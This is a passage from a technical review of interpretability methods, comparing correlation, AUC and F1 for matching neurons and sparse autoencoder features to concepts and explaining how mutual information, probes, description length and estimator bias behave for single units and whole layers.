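Spearman's score of 0.085 probably reflects how tied values were handled more than the use of ranks. In the simulation with ideal units, activity and label are both 0 or 1, so Spearman's correlation with averaged ranks is identical to Pearson's r. Yet at a base rate of 1 percent, deleting half the labels lowered the rescaled Pearson score by 0.147 and the Spearman score by 0.008, so the code must have ranked ties in some other way. The ImageNet results also suggest this. All the classes are equally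 common there, so with averaged ranks and few ties among the activations, Spearman would order the pairs just as the AUC does, but the AUC scored 0.94 and Spearman scored 0.002.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) provides further small, independent support for Pearson correlation over AUC. It matched autoencoder features to attributes of the recommended items and reports that correlation tracked the quality of a match better than AUC did. The paper presents this as an impression from the work, and complex nonlinear relationships were not expected in its data.

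### What happens when the sample is mostly top activations

Labeling every input takes a lot of work, so researchers often score a sample in which half the inputs are among those that activate the unit most and half are random. Bills and colleagues used this scheme in 2023 for neurons in a language model, and Bricken and colleagues used it for sparse autoencoder features. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2 percent and 25 random ones, Pearson correlation's score on known concepts dropped from 0.877 to 0.661. Pearson correlation also failed the extra-labels test, because it fell for only 60 percent of real units.

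At a base rate of 1 percent, the extra labels land on about 1 percent of the other inputs. There is a 78 percent chance (0.99²⁵) that none of the 25 random inputs gets an extra label, in which case the score can't change. In the simulation, the score fell for 23 percent of ideal units at this base rate, close to the 22 percent this calculation predicts. The scheme therefore turns correlation into something close to precision. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that neuron descriptions with very high correlations on such samples could have low F1 scores.

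Oversampling active inputs is harmless if one corrects for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues oversampled images for which the unit's activity and SigLIP's estimate of the concept's presence were both far from average. They weighted each image by its probability of selection under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

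Their study also found that paid raters mislabel an image about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, most of the positive labels for a rare concept would be wrong. With 100 true cases among 10,000 inputs, a single rater would correctly mark 87 and falsely mark about 1,290 others, so even a perfect unit would have an r of only 0.21 with the resulting labels. Combining several ratings by Bayes' rule, with the starting assumption that concepts are rare, cut the number of ratings needed for a given accuracy to about a fifth.

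### How far the ranking reaches

The 18 measures did not include distance correlation, the kernel measure HSIC, or a standard estimator of mutual information, so their absence from the five that passed is not evidence against them. The tested measure closest to mutual information was a weighted pointwise version that uses only active inputs, and its results were inconclusive and depended on its settings.

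The pass mark of 0.001 would also need to change before the test is applied to mutual information. For an ideal unit at a base rate of 0.01 percent, deleting half the labels reduces the mutual information from about 0.0015 to 0.0007 bits. Mutual information would fail the test because this drop is smaller than 0.001, even though it is more than half the original value. A relative cutoff would avoid this problem, and the AUC would still fail.

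A more serious limit is the choice of neurons. Those with known concepts were mostly classifier outputs, next-token outputs, linear probes and the concept neurons of a model trained to predict bird attributes. In all of these, training pushes activity up when the label is 1 and down when it is 0, and the researchers recorded that activity after a function had scaled it to between 0 and 1. Pearson's r suits such units very well. They are unlikely to include the U-shaped and middle-range responses it misses, so the experiment can't show how often those occur in hidden layers. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on their ranking.

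The label tests included hidden neurons in two settings, but the "correct" concept there was whichever label had the highest IoU with the neuron's top 0.5 percent of activations. A neuron that responded to a concept in some other way would have received the wrong label before the test began. The arithmetic about rare concepts still applies to any unit, because it doesn't depend on where the activity comes from.

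### Matching sparse autoencoder features to annotated concepts

Sparse autoencoder features are closer to what interpretability researchers study, but nobody knows their concepts in advance. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used images that people had annotated with 312 bird attributes in one dataset and 80 kinds of everyday object in another. They trained four types of autoencoder on the outputs of two image models, counted a feature as active when its value was above zero, and matched each concept to the feature with the highest F1.

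They also matched concepts to small groups of features, counting a group as active if any member was. The procedure starts with the best single feature, removes the cases it covers, adds the feature that best matches the rest, and repeats until F1 stops improving. Groups of up to three consistently scored higher than single features, which suggests that autoencoders often split a human concept into several parts. The matches still scored well below a linear probe on the image model's full output, so much of the information about the concepts was in that output but not in the matched features.

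F1 needs a baseline in such a search. An untrained autoencoder with random weights also produces matches, and they improve as it gets larger because there are more features to choose from. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score. Counting every activation above zero also affects F1, because each additional false activation lowers precision. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used synthetic data with known features and varied the number of features that autoencoders activated per input from 15 to 45. In four of five designs, F1 fell steadily as that number rose. A second score in the study tolerated the extra activations, so which autoencoder looks best can depend on the score.

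Klotz and colleagues tested whether a matched feature responds to the concept itself or only to something that accompanies it by changing one thing at a time in an image. They used an image generator to edit photographs of birds, for instance by making a plain breast spotted, and to remove single objects from everyday scenes. This gave them 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then checked whether the matched features switched on when an attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. With untrained autoencoders, this response was close to zero.

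On the birds, autoencoders with better F1 matches generally responded better to the edits. The exception was a design called TopK, whose matches kept improving as it grew to 2,048 features, while its response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the correlation between match and response was near zero for groups of features and negative for single features. The feature matched to "sports ball" is an example of how matching can go wrong. Its four most activating images all had to do with tennis, and one showed no ball.

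These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they don't show how well a particular feature's F1 predicts that feature's response. The edits are also imperfect. In a blind recheck, reviewers rejected about 11 percent of the bird pairs that an automatic filter had let through. Features matched to unedited attributes also switched in 21 percent of cases on birds and 12 percent on scenes. Klotz and colleagues call these rates low, but they show that a response to an edit need not be specific to the edited attribute.

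Their on-or-off matching predicted responses to the edits better than a method that used activation strength. This seems to contradict the finding that thresholds discard useful information, but they also measured the responses as on or off, which favors features chosen the same way.

In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used concepts with many values, such as animals, countries or days of the week. For each concept, they chose the features with the highest Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's r between two 0/1 variables and so equals 0.63 for our example unit. They then steered a language model by pushing its internal activity toward points that combined these features' directions. A second language model judged whether the output was about the concept, covered it broadly, read fluently and followed the original instruction.

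On the small Gemma-3-1B model, the selected features scored 0.99 out of 2. Methods that fitted a subspace to examples of the concept, centered on their average activity, scored between 1.54 and 1.59. Matthews correlation does not explain the whole gap, because the autoencoders had learned from general text and steering with their features did not start from the concept's average activity. When Appapogu and colleagues started from that average and moved in random directions, the score was 1.39, so much of the advantage on this model came from the starting point. Random directions did substantially worse on the other three models.

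## What mutual information says about a deterministic network

Unlike Pearson's r and the overlap scores, mutual information is zero only if the label and the component's activity are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence. It works largely as hoped for a single unit, but this generality makes it nearly useless for a whole layer.

### Entropy and mutual information

*Entropy* is a measure of uncertainty. An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for a fair coin landing heads and 6.64 bits for a 1-in-100 event. The entropy of a label C is its average surprisal. For a concept on 1 percent of tokens,

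H(C) = 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits.

It is this low because a guess of "absent" is nearly always right.

Now suppose we learn whether the unit in our table is active. On the 160 active tokens the concept is present half the time, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains. On the 9,840 silent tokens its probability drops to 0.2 percent, which leaves 0.021 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs, is the conditional entropy H(C|U), here 0.037 bits. The mutual information, or average reduction in uncertainty, is the difference:

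I(C; U) = H(C) − H(C|U) = 0.081 − 0.037 = 0.044 bits.

The unit therefore removes about 54 percent of the uncertainty. The percentage is easier to compare across concepts than the number of bits. If half the tokens had the concept and the unit kept its detection and false-positive rates, the mutual information would rise to 0.58 bits out of 1, but the percentage would rise to only 58 percent.

Mutual information does not depend on the shape of the relationship. The tense direction described earlier has an r of zero with "not in the present tense", but its activity determines the label, so the mutual information equals the label's entropy.

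Mutual information also stays the same under any invertible change to the activity. Versions A and B of our unit have very different correlations, but both have a mutual information of 0.060 bits, because swapping the values 10 and 0.5 turns one version into the other.

A third property is the *data-processing inequality*. For any function f, I(C; f(U)) ≤ I(C; U), so processing can remove information about the label but cannot add any. For example, reducing version A to "active" or "silent" lowers its mutual information from 0.060 to 0.044 bits.

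### Why every layer has the same score

A network without built-in randomness is deterministic, so the same text always produces the same activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showed what follows if, in addition, no two sentences produce the same activations. In that case a large enough lookup table could turn the activations back into the sentence. Going from the sentence S to the layer L is processing, and so is going back, so the inequality applies twice:

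I(C; S) ≥ I(C; L) ≥ I(C; S).

The layer therefore contains exactly as much information about the concept as the raw text. Pimentel and colleagues wrote about the language model BERT, but their argument relies only on its activations being unique, so it holds equally for a network with random weights. If the text determines whether the concept is present, every layer with unique activations contains all 0.081 bits of information about our concept. It also contains full information about whether the text has an odd number of letters.

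Pimentel and colleagues considered uniqueness a mild assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves it for decoder-only transformers, the design of most current language models. The weights for which two different prompts share the same state at their last token form a set of measure zero, so random initialization has zero probability of landing in it, and gradient descent does not move a network into it. The proof assumes smooth activation functions. The team also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in each of several language models and found no collisions, even with weights rounded to 4 bits. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision.

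They then recovered the prompts. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded state, then move to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small. The algorithm needs the states at all positions. Efficient recovery from the last state alone is an open problem, although the proof implies that this state contains the information.

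Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true of anything the preceding text determines, but a token's state can contain information about later text only insofar as the earlier text predicts it. The same result also makes a positive finding trivial, because "this layer contains information about deception" is true even of an untrained network if the text determines whether there is deception.

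### Infinite information about the input

Some researchers measure the mutual information between a layer and the input to see how much of the input the layer has discarded. When the input is treated as continuous, as images and sounds often are, this mutual information is usually infinite. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves this for almost every choice of weights with common activation functions such as tanh.

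If a neuron copies an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first decimal digit of its output gives 3.3 bits of information about the input, the second gives another 3.3, and so on without end, so the mutual information is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) generalizes this argument by cutting the output into ever finer slices of equal probability. Information about a concept label can't grow without limit because it never exceeds the label's entropy.

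When the true mutual information is infinite, any finite estimate of it mostly reflects how the researcher made the estimate. Basirat, Geiger and Roth (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective on Information Plane Analysis*, argue that estimates made by sorting activations into bins measure the geometry of the activations. In one of their digit classifiers, a penalty on large weights shrank the activations of a two-neuron layer from a region of about 47 by 69 to one of 7 by 7. With bins of fixed width, the estimated information fell only because the same points now occupied fewer bins.

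### Why a single unit is different

A unit can lose information by giving many inputs the same value. The unit in our table outputs zero on 9,840 tokens, so its output doesn't distinguish the 20 that contain the concept from the 9,820 that don't. Its mutual information could be anything from zero to 0.081 bits, depending on what it responds to, so we can learn something about the unit from the score. This also applies to sparse autoencoder features and ReLU neurons, which are exactly zero on many inputs.

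A direction in a layer is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. With almost any choice of weights, this sum takes a different value on every prompt and has no such exact zeros, so at unlimited precision it contains all the information that the layer contains about the prompt. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about narrow layers, which can keep information in arbitrarily small variations in their activations.

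In practice, rounding solves the problem for a single unit. If we sort the unit's activity on 10,000 tokens into ten equally full levels, each level holds about 1,000 tokens and the fine variations disappear. The score then measures how well the coarse level predicts the concept. Rounding doesn't help with a layer of 4,000 neurons. Even two levels per neuron give 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, so nearly every token still has its own combination. Basirat and colleagues note that this happens in image networks even with wide bins.

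### What a probe's score guarantees

Nobody can compute H(C|L) directly for a layer, because that would require the true probability of the concept given every possible pattern of activity. A probe supplies a substitute. Let q be the probability it assigns to the correct label on each input. Its *cross-entropy* is the average of log₂(1/q), and this equals

H(C|L) + KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. KL is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(C|L), and

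I(C; L) ≥ H(C) − cross-entropy.

For our unit, a probe might give the concept a probability of 0.6 when the unit is active and 0.004 when it is silent. Its cross-entropy is 0.038 bits, which guarantees a mutual information of at least 0.043 bits. The true value is 0.044 bits. A second probe that gives 0.999 and 0.0001 makes the same yes-or-no decisions, but its confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy to 0.106 bits. Its bound is −0.026 bits, which is uninformative because mutual information is never negative. The bound therefore depends on the probe's calibration as well as its accuracy. It also has to be computed on inputs the probe was not trained on, and with a finite test set it holds only up to sampling error.

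### Should probes be simple?

Many researchers prefer simple probes. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the network. They suggested choosing probes that do well on the real labels and badly on random ones.

Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the lower bound. Apart from sampling error, every probe underestimates the information, so the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate, however complex it is. They also saw no reason to penalize memorization, since it is part of knowing a language. The number of layers is not a good measure of a probe's complexity either, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if that layer is wide enough.

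In reply, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) pointed out in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that cross-entropy can be low either because the layer has much information about the label or because the probe closely fits the true probabilities, which makes the KL divergence small.

Each side is right about a different use of a probe. A probe's cross-entropy can't fall below H(C|L), however closely the probe fits, so a low cross-entropy on new inputs always proves that the information is there. But a difference between two layers may come entirely from the KL term, and comparing two lower bounds doesn't show which true value is larger.

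Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show that such comparisons can mislead. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from either BERT's activations or fastText vectors, which depend on the word but not its context. A BERT vector in principle determines the word, so it can't have less information about the part of speech than the word's fastText vector. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, the best BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for the best fastText probe. The researchers attribute this contradiction to the difficulty of fitting the probes with limited data.

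Zhu and Rudzicz recommend selecting probes by how much they outperform a randomized control, and they find that smaller probes usually do better by that standard. The control can randomize either the labels or the activations, and they report that the two methods agree closely. However, across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two methods were only 0.09 to 0.16, about the same as the low correlations the paper used as benchmarks. The methods may be nearly equivalent in theory, but these correlations are weak evidence that they select the same probes.

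Pimentel and colleagues concluded that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They suggested that researchers want to know how easy the information is to extract, which needs its own definition.

### Usable information

Amjad and Geiger give an example of two networks that each separate two equally common classes. The output determines the class in both networks, so the mutual information between output and class is 1 bit in both. In the first network, the outputs for the two classes lie on opposite sides of 0.5, while in the second, half of each class lies above 0.5 and half below. Thresholding the output at 0.5 therefore gives 1 bit about the class in the first network and 0 bits in the second.

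Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, capture the difference by restricting the predictors. One first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. The V-entropy of the label given the activity, H_V(C|L), is the lowest average surprisal that any member of V can achieve. H_V(C) is the lowest that members of V can achieve when they ignore the activity, which the definition always allows them to do. The usable information is the difference,

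I_V(L → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|L).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, it is the amount of the label's variance that linear regression explains. For a single unit, that amount is r² times the label's variance, so squared correlation is a rescaled form of usable information.

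Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But until someone decrypts it, it has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code.

Networks can do something similar on a small scale. The tense direction has no usable information for a linear probe because its r is zero. Suppose one ReLU neuron passes the positive values and another passes the negative values with the sign flipped. Their sum is the absolute value, which a linear probe can use. The two neurons raise the linearly usable information from zero to its maximum without adding any mutual information.

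Independent variables still score zero under this restriction, but so can dependent ones, as the tense direction shows. The restriction also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably limited families, including linear ones, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, don't restrict the probe but penalize its complexity. In their setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels well, she can send a probe and then only the bits needed to correct its predictions, but a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

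There are two ways to compute the total. The *variational code* charges for the probe's weights directly, at a lower price for weights that needn't be precise. The *online code* never sends the weights:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without any compression.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on these labels.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels, then both retrain on everything sent so far.
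4. They repeat this with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The code is short when a probe learns quickly from a layer. The average saving, compared with sending the labels without the activations, can't exceed the mutual information, but unlike mutual information it can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. Voita and Titov compared ELMo, an early language model, with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the word vectors. Probes on the first layer above the word vectors predicted parts of speech with 97.8 percent accuracy in the trained network and 95.7 percent in the random one. The online codes were 192,000 bits long for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one.

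Description length also showed when a probe was only memorizing. When each word was given a fixed random tag, a probe on the word vectors predicted these tags with 96.3 percent accuracy, compared with 93.7 percent for the real parts of speech, but the random tags needed a code nearly twice as long. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten probe designs tested, even though accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them.

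The advantage was less clear on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. With the variational code, the trained network's second layer needed slightly more bits than the random one's (56,800 versus 54,300), while with the online code it needed fewer. Voita and Titov found that the two codes otherwise agreed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the online code gave much tighter estimates. The online result depends on the order of the data, so the 2026 study averages over ten random orders.

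In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combine a complexity penalty with a limit on computing time. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data within the time limit. The program's length, which they call *epiplexity*, measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can learn, and the remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. For example, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits into n has at most k bits of ordinary entropy, but for an observer limited to polynomial time it contains nearly n bits of randomness and almost no structure. They developed the measure for choosing training data but also define a version for predicting labels from inputs, which resembles description-length probing with a time limit.

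### Bayesian mutual information

Description length grows without limit as the dataset grows, so two description lengths can be compared only if they are computed on the same amount of data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, prefer a quantity that converges as the dataset grows. They treat the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labeled examples. The *Bayesian mutual information* is the agent's average surprisal at new labels without the activations, minus its average surprisal with them.

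Bayesian mutual information can be negative. Suppose the label and the unit's activity are independent, both are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent has seen no data but expects them to match with probability 2/3. Using the activity makes the agent's predictions of the label worse, raising its average surprisal from 1 bit to 1.085 bits, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

As N grows, the quantity approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family of probes includes the correct one, and otherwise the usable information for that family. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore focus on how quickly it rises. They consider it arbitrary to allow only linear probes, so they limit the data instead. On grammatical relations between English words, BERT, ALBERT and another similar model had negative scores with few examples, because the probes overfitted their long activation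 vectors. The simpler fastText vectors were already useful with that little data, but ALBERT scored highest when there was plenty. Which representation makes the information easier to extract therefore depends on how many labeled examples the probe is trained on.

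## Bias in mutual information estimators

Mutual information is a meaningful score for a single unit, but researchers still have to estimate it from a sample. Some estimators sort the activations into bins, some compare distances between neighboring tokens, and others train a neural network. For a rare concept, the error of a badly chosen estimator can be as large as the mutual information itself.

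### Binning

The simplest estimator sorts the tokens by activation and divides them into bins, often with the same number of tokens in each. Counting the tokens with and without the concept in each bin gives a table like the one for our example unit, but with more rows. The *plug-in estimate* is the mutual information computed by treating each cell's share of the sample as its true probability.

This estimate is too high on average. For a table with r rows and s columns and a large sample of n tokens, the bias is about

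(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n nats,

where a nat is 1.44 bits. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) proves this by adding up the errors in three entropies. A sample usually looks less varied than the population it came from, so a plug-in entropy is too low, by about the number of cells minus one, divided by 2n. Mutual information is the entropy of the rows plus the entropy of the columns minus the entropy of the whole table. The whole table has the most cells, so its entropy is the furthest below the truth, and subtracting it makes the mutual information too high.

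Suppose a researcher has 1,000 tokens, 10 of them with the concept, and sorts them into 100 bins of 10 by the activity of an unrelated unit. About two times in three, the 10 concept tokens all land in different bins. Each of those bins then has a concept share of 1 in 10, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and the other 90 bins have none. The average is 0.047 bits, compared with 0.081 bits without the unit, so the unrelated unit appears to provide 0.034 bits of information about the concept. Our example unit, which detects 80 percent of the concept's tokens, has a true mutual information of 0.044 bits.

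The result depends heavily on the number of bins:

| Bins | Tokens per bin | Average score of an unrelated unit | Bias according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.001 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 10 | 100 | 0.008 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 100 | 10 | 0.035 bits | 0.071 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.081 bits | 0.72 bits |

In the last row every bin holds one token, so the bin always "predicts" the label and any unit gets a perfect score.

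The Miller–Madow correction, a standard remedy, subtracts the bias predicted by the formula from the estimate. With 100 bins this gives 0.035 − 0.071 = −0.036 bits, but mutual information cannot be negative. The formula assumes a large sample. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) restricts a closely related correction to data in which every possible response occurs many times, whereas the bins here contain an average of 0.1 concept tokens each.

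*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared four bias corrections on real networks. When there were few distinct activity patterns relative to the number of inputs, the Miller–Madow correction averaged 0.11 bits on an estimate of 1.44 bits. That was less than the variation between training runs, so the uncorrected estimate was good enough. When there were many distinct patterns, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.2 bits. A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but the more sophisticated corrections failed in the same conditions without any such sign.

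Using fewer bins reduces the bias but loses detail about the unit's activity. Our example unit is active on 1.6 percent of tokens. With ten bins holding equal numbers of tokens, its active tokens share the top bin with more than five times as many silent ones, and its true mutual information drops from 0.044 to 0.021 bits. Two unequal bins, "active" and "silent", are better for a sparse unit because they keep the full 0.044 bits and add a bias of only 0.0007 bits.

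Binning works well when data are plentiful. With 100,000 tokens and 100 bins, the bias is only 0.0007 bits. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) mostly reports plug-in estimates because its experiments could generate as many samples as needed. When all units have the same number of bins, the bias raises the scores of unrelated units by the same amount on average, so it distorts the ranking less than the scores. The raw estimate favors units with more levels than others, and *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) corrects for the size of each table before ranking pairs of variables.

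### Nearest neighbors

In 2004, Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, described an estimator that doesn't need bins. It takes two continuous variables, such as a neuron's activity X and a graded sentiment score Y, and works as follows:

1. Pick a token and find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is a small number such as 3. The distance between two tokens is the difference in X or the difference in Y, whichever is larger.
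2. Count the tokens whose X value is closer than this distance (n_x) and the tokens whose Y value is (n_y).
3. Do this for all N tokens and compute ψ(k) + ψ(N) − the average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm except for small numbers, so the result is roughly the average of ln(kN / (n_x n_y)). If X and Y are independent, the share of tokens near a given token in both X and Y is about the product of the shares near it in each, so k/N is about (n_x/N)(n_y/N) and the logarithm is about zero. If they are dependent, tokens with similar X also tend to have similar Y, and the logarithm is positive.

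Kraskov and colleagues' estimates for independent variables were zero in every case they tried, within statistical errors of 0.001 nats or less. They conjectured that this always holds but had no proof. A larger k, the number of nearest neighbors used, gives less scatter but more bias. They suggest a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes, but up to half the sample size for testing independence, where the bias isn't a concern. The method can fail on very skewed variables, as it did on one distribution until they took logarithms of both variables.

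A 0/1 label isn't continuous, so Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, changed the search:

1. Pick a token and find the distance in activity to its k-th nearest neighbor among the tokens with the same label.
2. Count all the tokens within that distance, whatever their label. Call this number m.
3. Average ψ(N) + ψ(k) − ψ(N_c) − ψ(m) over all tokens, where N_c is the number of tokens that share the chosen token's label.

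Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens have the concept and k is 3. If the third-nearest concept token to a given concept token is also the sixth-nearest token overall, concept tokens are crowded together there, and the given token's term in the average is 5.5 bits. If the unit's activation were unrelated to the concept, the third-nearest concept token would be about the 300th-nearest token overall, and the term would be around zero.

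When label and activity are independent and there are no ties, Ross's estimate averages exactly zero, because the labels of a token's neighbors are then in random order. With 1,000 tokens and 10 positives, an unrelated unit would typically score within a few thousandths of a bit of zero, whereas using 100 bins would give it an average score of 0.035 bits. Ross's estimator is therefore much better than fine binning for screening many units.

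Ross also compared the two methods on simulated data with three labels. With 10,000 points, the best bin size was about 100 points for one distribution and about 600 for the other. Simple properties of the data, such as the sample size or the frequency of each label, did not indicate which size to use. The nearest-neighbor estimate was accurate on both distributions with a small k.

### Ties, rare labels and strong dependence

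The main weakness of nearest-neighbor methods for interpretability is that they handle tied values badly. Our example unit has an activation of exactly zero on 9,840 tokens. Each of these tokens is therefore at distance zero from its third-nearest neighbor and from all the others. Applying Ross's formula literally with k = 3 gives an m of about 9,840 for nearly every token and an estimate of around −12 bits.

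Kraskov and colleagues recommend adding random noise, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰, to break ties. On our unit, this puts the silent tokens in random order, so the formula recovers the concept's share among them and the estimate averages the true value, 0.044 bits. When more than k neighbors tie, *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) instead counts all of them, not just k, and replaces the digamma function, which assumes continuous data, with an ordinary logarithm. Anyone reporting a nearest-neighbor score for a sparse autoencoder feature should therefore say how the code treats ties.

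Rare labels cause a different problem because a token's third-nearest neighbor with the same label may be far away. If only 10 tokens have the concept and they form five tight pairs at different activation levels, each token's third-nearest neighbor among them lies outside its pair, so an estimate with k = 3 mostly misses the pattern. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which used Ross's method on right-or-wrong answers to test questions, predicts that the best k will be smaller than for two continuous variables.

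By contrast, one well-known failure of these estimators hardly affects concept labels. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proved that the Kraskov estimator needs a sample that grows exponentially with the true mutual information. The counts n_x and n_y are at least k, so for two scalar variables the estimate can't exceed about ln N, however strong the dependence. Getting within 0.1 nats of a true value of 10 nats takes at least 20,000 samples when k is 1, and in practice many more.

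The estimator is biased because it assumes that points are spread evenly through the box around each token's neighbors. If two variables are almost a function of each other, the points lie along a thin line through the box. Gao and colleagues fit a small rotated box to the line and correct for the empty space. On a five-dimensional linear relationship, their version was accurate with 100 samples, while the original estimator had not converged with 100,000. The gain was smaller for curved relationships, where the points in a box may not lie along a straight line.

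Gao and colleagues note that the exponential sample requirement does not greatly hinder telling dependence from independence. For a yes/no label, whose mutual information is at most 1 bit (0.69 nats), their minimum sample is three tokens. The requirement matters when comparing two neurons that are near copies of each other, or a neuron with a finely graded concept.

### Training a network to recognize real pairs

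Whole layers have too many dimensions for binning or nearest-neighbor estimators to be accurate. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, tested the Kraskov nearest-neighbor estimator on pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of information. Its estimates ranged from 1 to 2.8 bits, even with 16,384 samples.

*Variational* estimators train a network, the critic, to tell real pairs (x, y) from pairs made by shuffling. The critic gives each pair a score T(x, y), and the estimate comes from comparing the scores. Three common versions are:

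- MINE: the average of T over real pairs − ln(the average of e^T over shuffled pairs).
- NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan: the average of T over real pairs − the average of e^(T−1) over shuffled pairs.
- InfoNCE: in a batch of K real pairs, the average over i of ln[e^T(xᵢ, yᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ, yⱼ))].

With exact averages, none of these estimates can exceed the true mutual information. MINE and NWJ reach it when T equals a constant plus the logarithm of how many times more likely the pair is under the real distribution than under independence.

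An InfoNCE estimate can't exceed ln K nats, where K is the batch size. The estimator divides the real pair's score by the average score of K pairs, one of which is the real pair, so the ratio is at most K. For a batch of 128, the limit is 7 bits. Abdelaleem and colleagues saw estimates plateau at this limit on data with a true value of 8 bits.

MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates can be unreliable because the average of e^T over shuffled pairs can depend mostly on a few rare pairs for which e^T is very large. McAllester and Stratos point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2020) that an event with probability 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not occurring in N samples. An estimate that allows for such unseen pairs can't be more than ln N.

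Their main theorem applies to any method that computes a number from N samples and guarantees, for every distribution, that this number is below the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. If N is at least 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96, whatever the distribution.

The proof constructs a second distribution that keeps the common outcomes of the original and replaces the rare ones with a limited number of equally likely outcomes. A sample of size N will hardly ever contain the same rare outcome twice, so it looks the same under both distributions. But the second distribution has so few outcomes that its entropy, and therefore its mutual information, is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. A method that must be correct for the second distribution can't give a higher value for the original. McAllester and Stratos also found an error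 in the proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples; the number it needs grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

These limits rarely matter for concept labels. With 10,000 tokens, the theorem allows a guaranteed bound of up to 34 bits, but a yes/no concept can't carry more than 1 bit, and one with a base rate of 1 percent can't carry more than 0.081 bits. The limits matter when a researcher estimates the mutual information between two layers, or between a layer and its input, because the true value may be hundreds of bits or infinite.

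For a yes/no concept, MINE and NWJ also offer little that a probe doesn't. Suppose a probe gives the label c the probability q(c|x), and p(c) is the label's overall frequency. With ln[q(c|x)/p(c)] as the critic, MINE's second term is zero and its estimate is the probe's lower bound on mutual information, H(C) minus the probe's cross-entropy. NWJ gives the same bound if we add 1 to the critic.

InfoNCE is a poor fit for rare concepts because it contrasts tokens within a batch, and many batches contain no concept token. At a base rate of 1 percent, this is true of 28 percent of batches of 128 tokens. All the labels in such a batch are the same, so the estimate is zero.

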